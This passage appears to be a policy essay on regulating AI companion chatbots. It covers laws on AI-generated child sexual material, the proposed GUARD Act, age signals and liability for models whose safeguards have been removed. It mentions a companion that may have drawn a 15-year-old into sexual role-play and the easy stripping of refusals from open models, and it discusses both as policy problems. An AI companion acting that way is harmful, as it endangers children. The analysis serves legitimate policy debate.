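In the United States, possessing sexual images of a real child is a crime, including images made by altering an ordinary photograph. New York updated its penal code in 2025 to cover AI-generated material in response to programs that "undress" photographs, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Expanding Historic Empire AI Consortium*. A separate federal law bans obscene drawings and computer images of children even if the children do not exist. But in 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about obscenity to dismiss a charge of possessing such images at home, and prosecutors appealed.

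Text is harder to prosecute than images. American obscenity law can cover writing, but it mainly punishes people who sell or send obscene material. An adult who role-plays a sexual scene with a fictional child, entirely on a home computer and without pictures, may therefore not be committing a federal crime. A site that distributes such scenarios faces more legal risk.

Other countries differ on whether their laws against child abuse material cover text. Britain's law on non-photographic material covers possession of images but not of text. Canada's Criminal Code also covers some written material, but the country's Supreme Court made an exception in 2001 for writing that a person creates alone and keeps private. It is an open question whether someone who prompts a model creates the result "alone". Australian definitions of child abuse material can include text about imaginary children.

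These laws could also expose the girl to prosecution. If the companion drew her into sexual role-play in which she was 15, the transcript saved on her computer might be illegal to possess where the legal definition covers text. Legislators who extend such laws to AI role-play should exempt children from prosecution for conversations about themselves.

### Rules for sellers

Businesses that install companions for customers or sell them on devices are the easiest to regulate, because they have an address, earn money from the product and choose which model it starts with. The EU directive already makes these businesses liable, and other countries could copy it. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, told the Bureau that chatbots should have to meet safety rules before they reach users, as toys and cars do.

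California's SB 867 sets a four-year ban on making or selling chatbot toys for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). The ban is simple to enforce in shops, but it also blocks well-designed toys, and it doesn't cover companion software on a teenager's general-purpose computer.

Sellers should be judged on the product as sold, since a customer may replace the model an hour after delivery. A seller should be responsible for a device that arrives with no crisis check and a model whose safeguards have been removed, but not for a model the buyer installs later. These rules would not have protected the girl, because she didn't buy anything.

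### Rules for volunteer maintainers

The best reason to regulate the maintainers of a companion application is that only they can add a safeguard to every new copy. The proposed GUARD Act might apply to them. It would bar providers from making AI companions available to anyone under 18, require age checks, and punish companies whose chatbots push children towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, after raising the criminal fine to $250,000 per offence, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). If it doesn't pass both houses before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

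Senator Ted Cruz voted for the GUARD Act but also proposed a rival bill based on family accounts that parents manage. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced another in June, the SAFE KIDS Act, which sets out a framework for chatbot providers that emphasises safety, privacy and parents' control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced further bills in August that conflict with a package the House had already passed.

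Privacy is the most common objection. The Software and Information Industry Association warned the committee about large-scale collection of identity documents, and Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act despite concerns about data security. EFF argues that important definitions remain unclear, according to Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). The bill lets providers rely on information that an operating system or app store already holds. That would suit volunteers much better than collecting passports, which they have no safe way to store.

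Free expression is a harder problem. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, so a law that punished people for publishing a companion program would face a serious challenge. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, and supporters of age checks for companions can cite that decision. But it concerned sexual material that children have no right to see, while companions also talk about homework, religion and politics.

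Heavy fines might also make the available companions less safe. A hobbyist threatened with a $250,000 fine would probably stop publishing or publish anonymously, and careful developers have more reason to quit than careless ones. The programs that remain could be the ones without quiet hours or a crisis check.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a gentler approach to organisations that support free software intended for commercial use, which it calls open-source software stewards. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines. Similar rules could require large companion projects to publish a page of known risks and to include a crisis check and a limit on unprompted speech, both on by default. The girl could have switched off the check and the limit, but she might never have tried.

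### Rules for model makers and hosts

In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards removed, and Representative Andy Ogles called it "frightening" how readily available such models were, WXXI News reports.

A strict rule would make a model's original maker liable for harm caused by altered copies. Makers can foresee this harm because they know that strangers will remove the model's refusals within days, and they are better able to pay for it than anyone else in the chain. But no maker can yet reliably prevent people from removing refusals, so the rule would amount to a ban on open weights in any country that adopted it, with the drawbacks that the technology companies described in their July letter. It would also be hard to enforce against foreign makers, including the Chinese companies behind many of the models that people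 run at home.

A narrower rule would require model makers to test their unaltered models as companions and publish the results. The cost would be small for a company that can afford to train a model. The results might have helped the girl choose a safer model if she had been looking for a good one, but not if she wanted one that never refused.

The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, notes that hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to WXXI News. But a novelist and a troubled 15-year-old may download the same file, and the report warns that it can be difficult to distinguish legitimate uses from malicious ones after release.

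The rule could therefore depend on who is downloading. A host could offer safeguard-removed models only to adults' accounts, using the same age signal as an app store, and keep verified contact details for anyone who uploads one. Researchers and novelists would keep their access. Opponents can fairly object that verification ends anonymous publishing, which some people need for good reasons. A host could partly address this by letting established users vouch for a pseudonymous uploader. Files could also move to sites in other countries, but the girl took the first model she found in a search.

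Australia's dealings with Hugging Face suggest that a regulator can influence a foreign host that wants to keep operating in the regulator's country. Nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people misuse the models as a result.

### Rules for operating systems

Age signals may be the most promising basis for new rules, because an application can read one while everything stays on the user's computer. An obvious next step would be for legislators to close the gap for free operating systems by requiring Linux distributors to send signals too. That would remove the easiest way for a technically minded teenager to get around the law.

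Requiring free operating systems to include the feature would be a mistake, because anyone can remove it and publish the result. The requirement would burden volunteers without stopping the teenagers it targets. In May 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the open-source exemption an improvement while opposing the rest of the law. Parents who want protection on such a system would do better with an optional age setting that developers of companion applications agree to respect.

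If every website and program can request a signal showing whether a child is at the keyboard, people looking for children can request it too, and this risk grows as signals become more widely used. California's amendment prohibits requesting a signal unless a law requires it. Legislators elsewhere who adopt the signal should also adopt that clause.

### Rules for users

The last possibility is to make it illegal to possess or run a model whose safeguards have been removed. The argument for this is that the user is the only person the local police can certainly reach. But in this case the law would make the girl in hospital the offender. The police could also enforce it only by searching private computers, and most of the people they found would be writing fiction or testing software.

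Laws against specific acts are easier to defend. A user who clones an ex-partner's voice to humiliate them, or turns a classmate's photograph into a sexual image, harms someone whichever model they use. The victim can complain, and the police have a reason to examine that user's computer rather than everyone's.

Parents are a more difficult case. A father who knew that his daughter was using an altered model and did nothing might be negligent under ordinary law, but most parents would not recognise such a model. Punishing them for something they could not have understood would not protect their children. It would help parents more if the application stated plainly on its opening screen that the connected model had failed a safety test.
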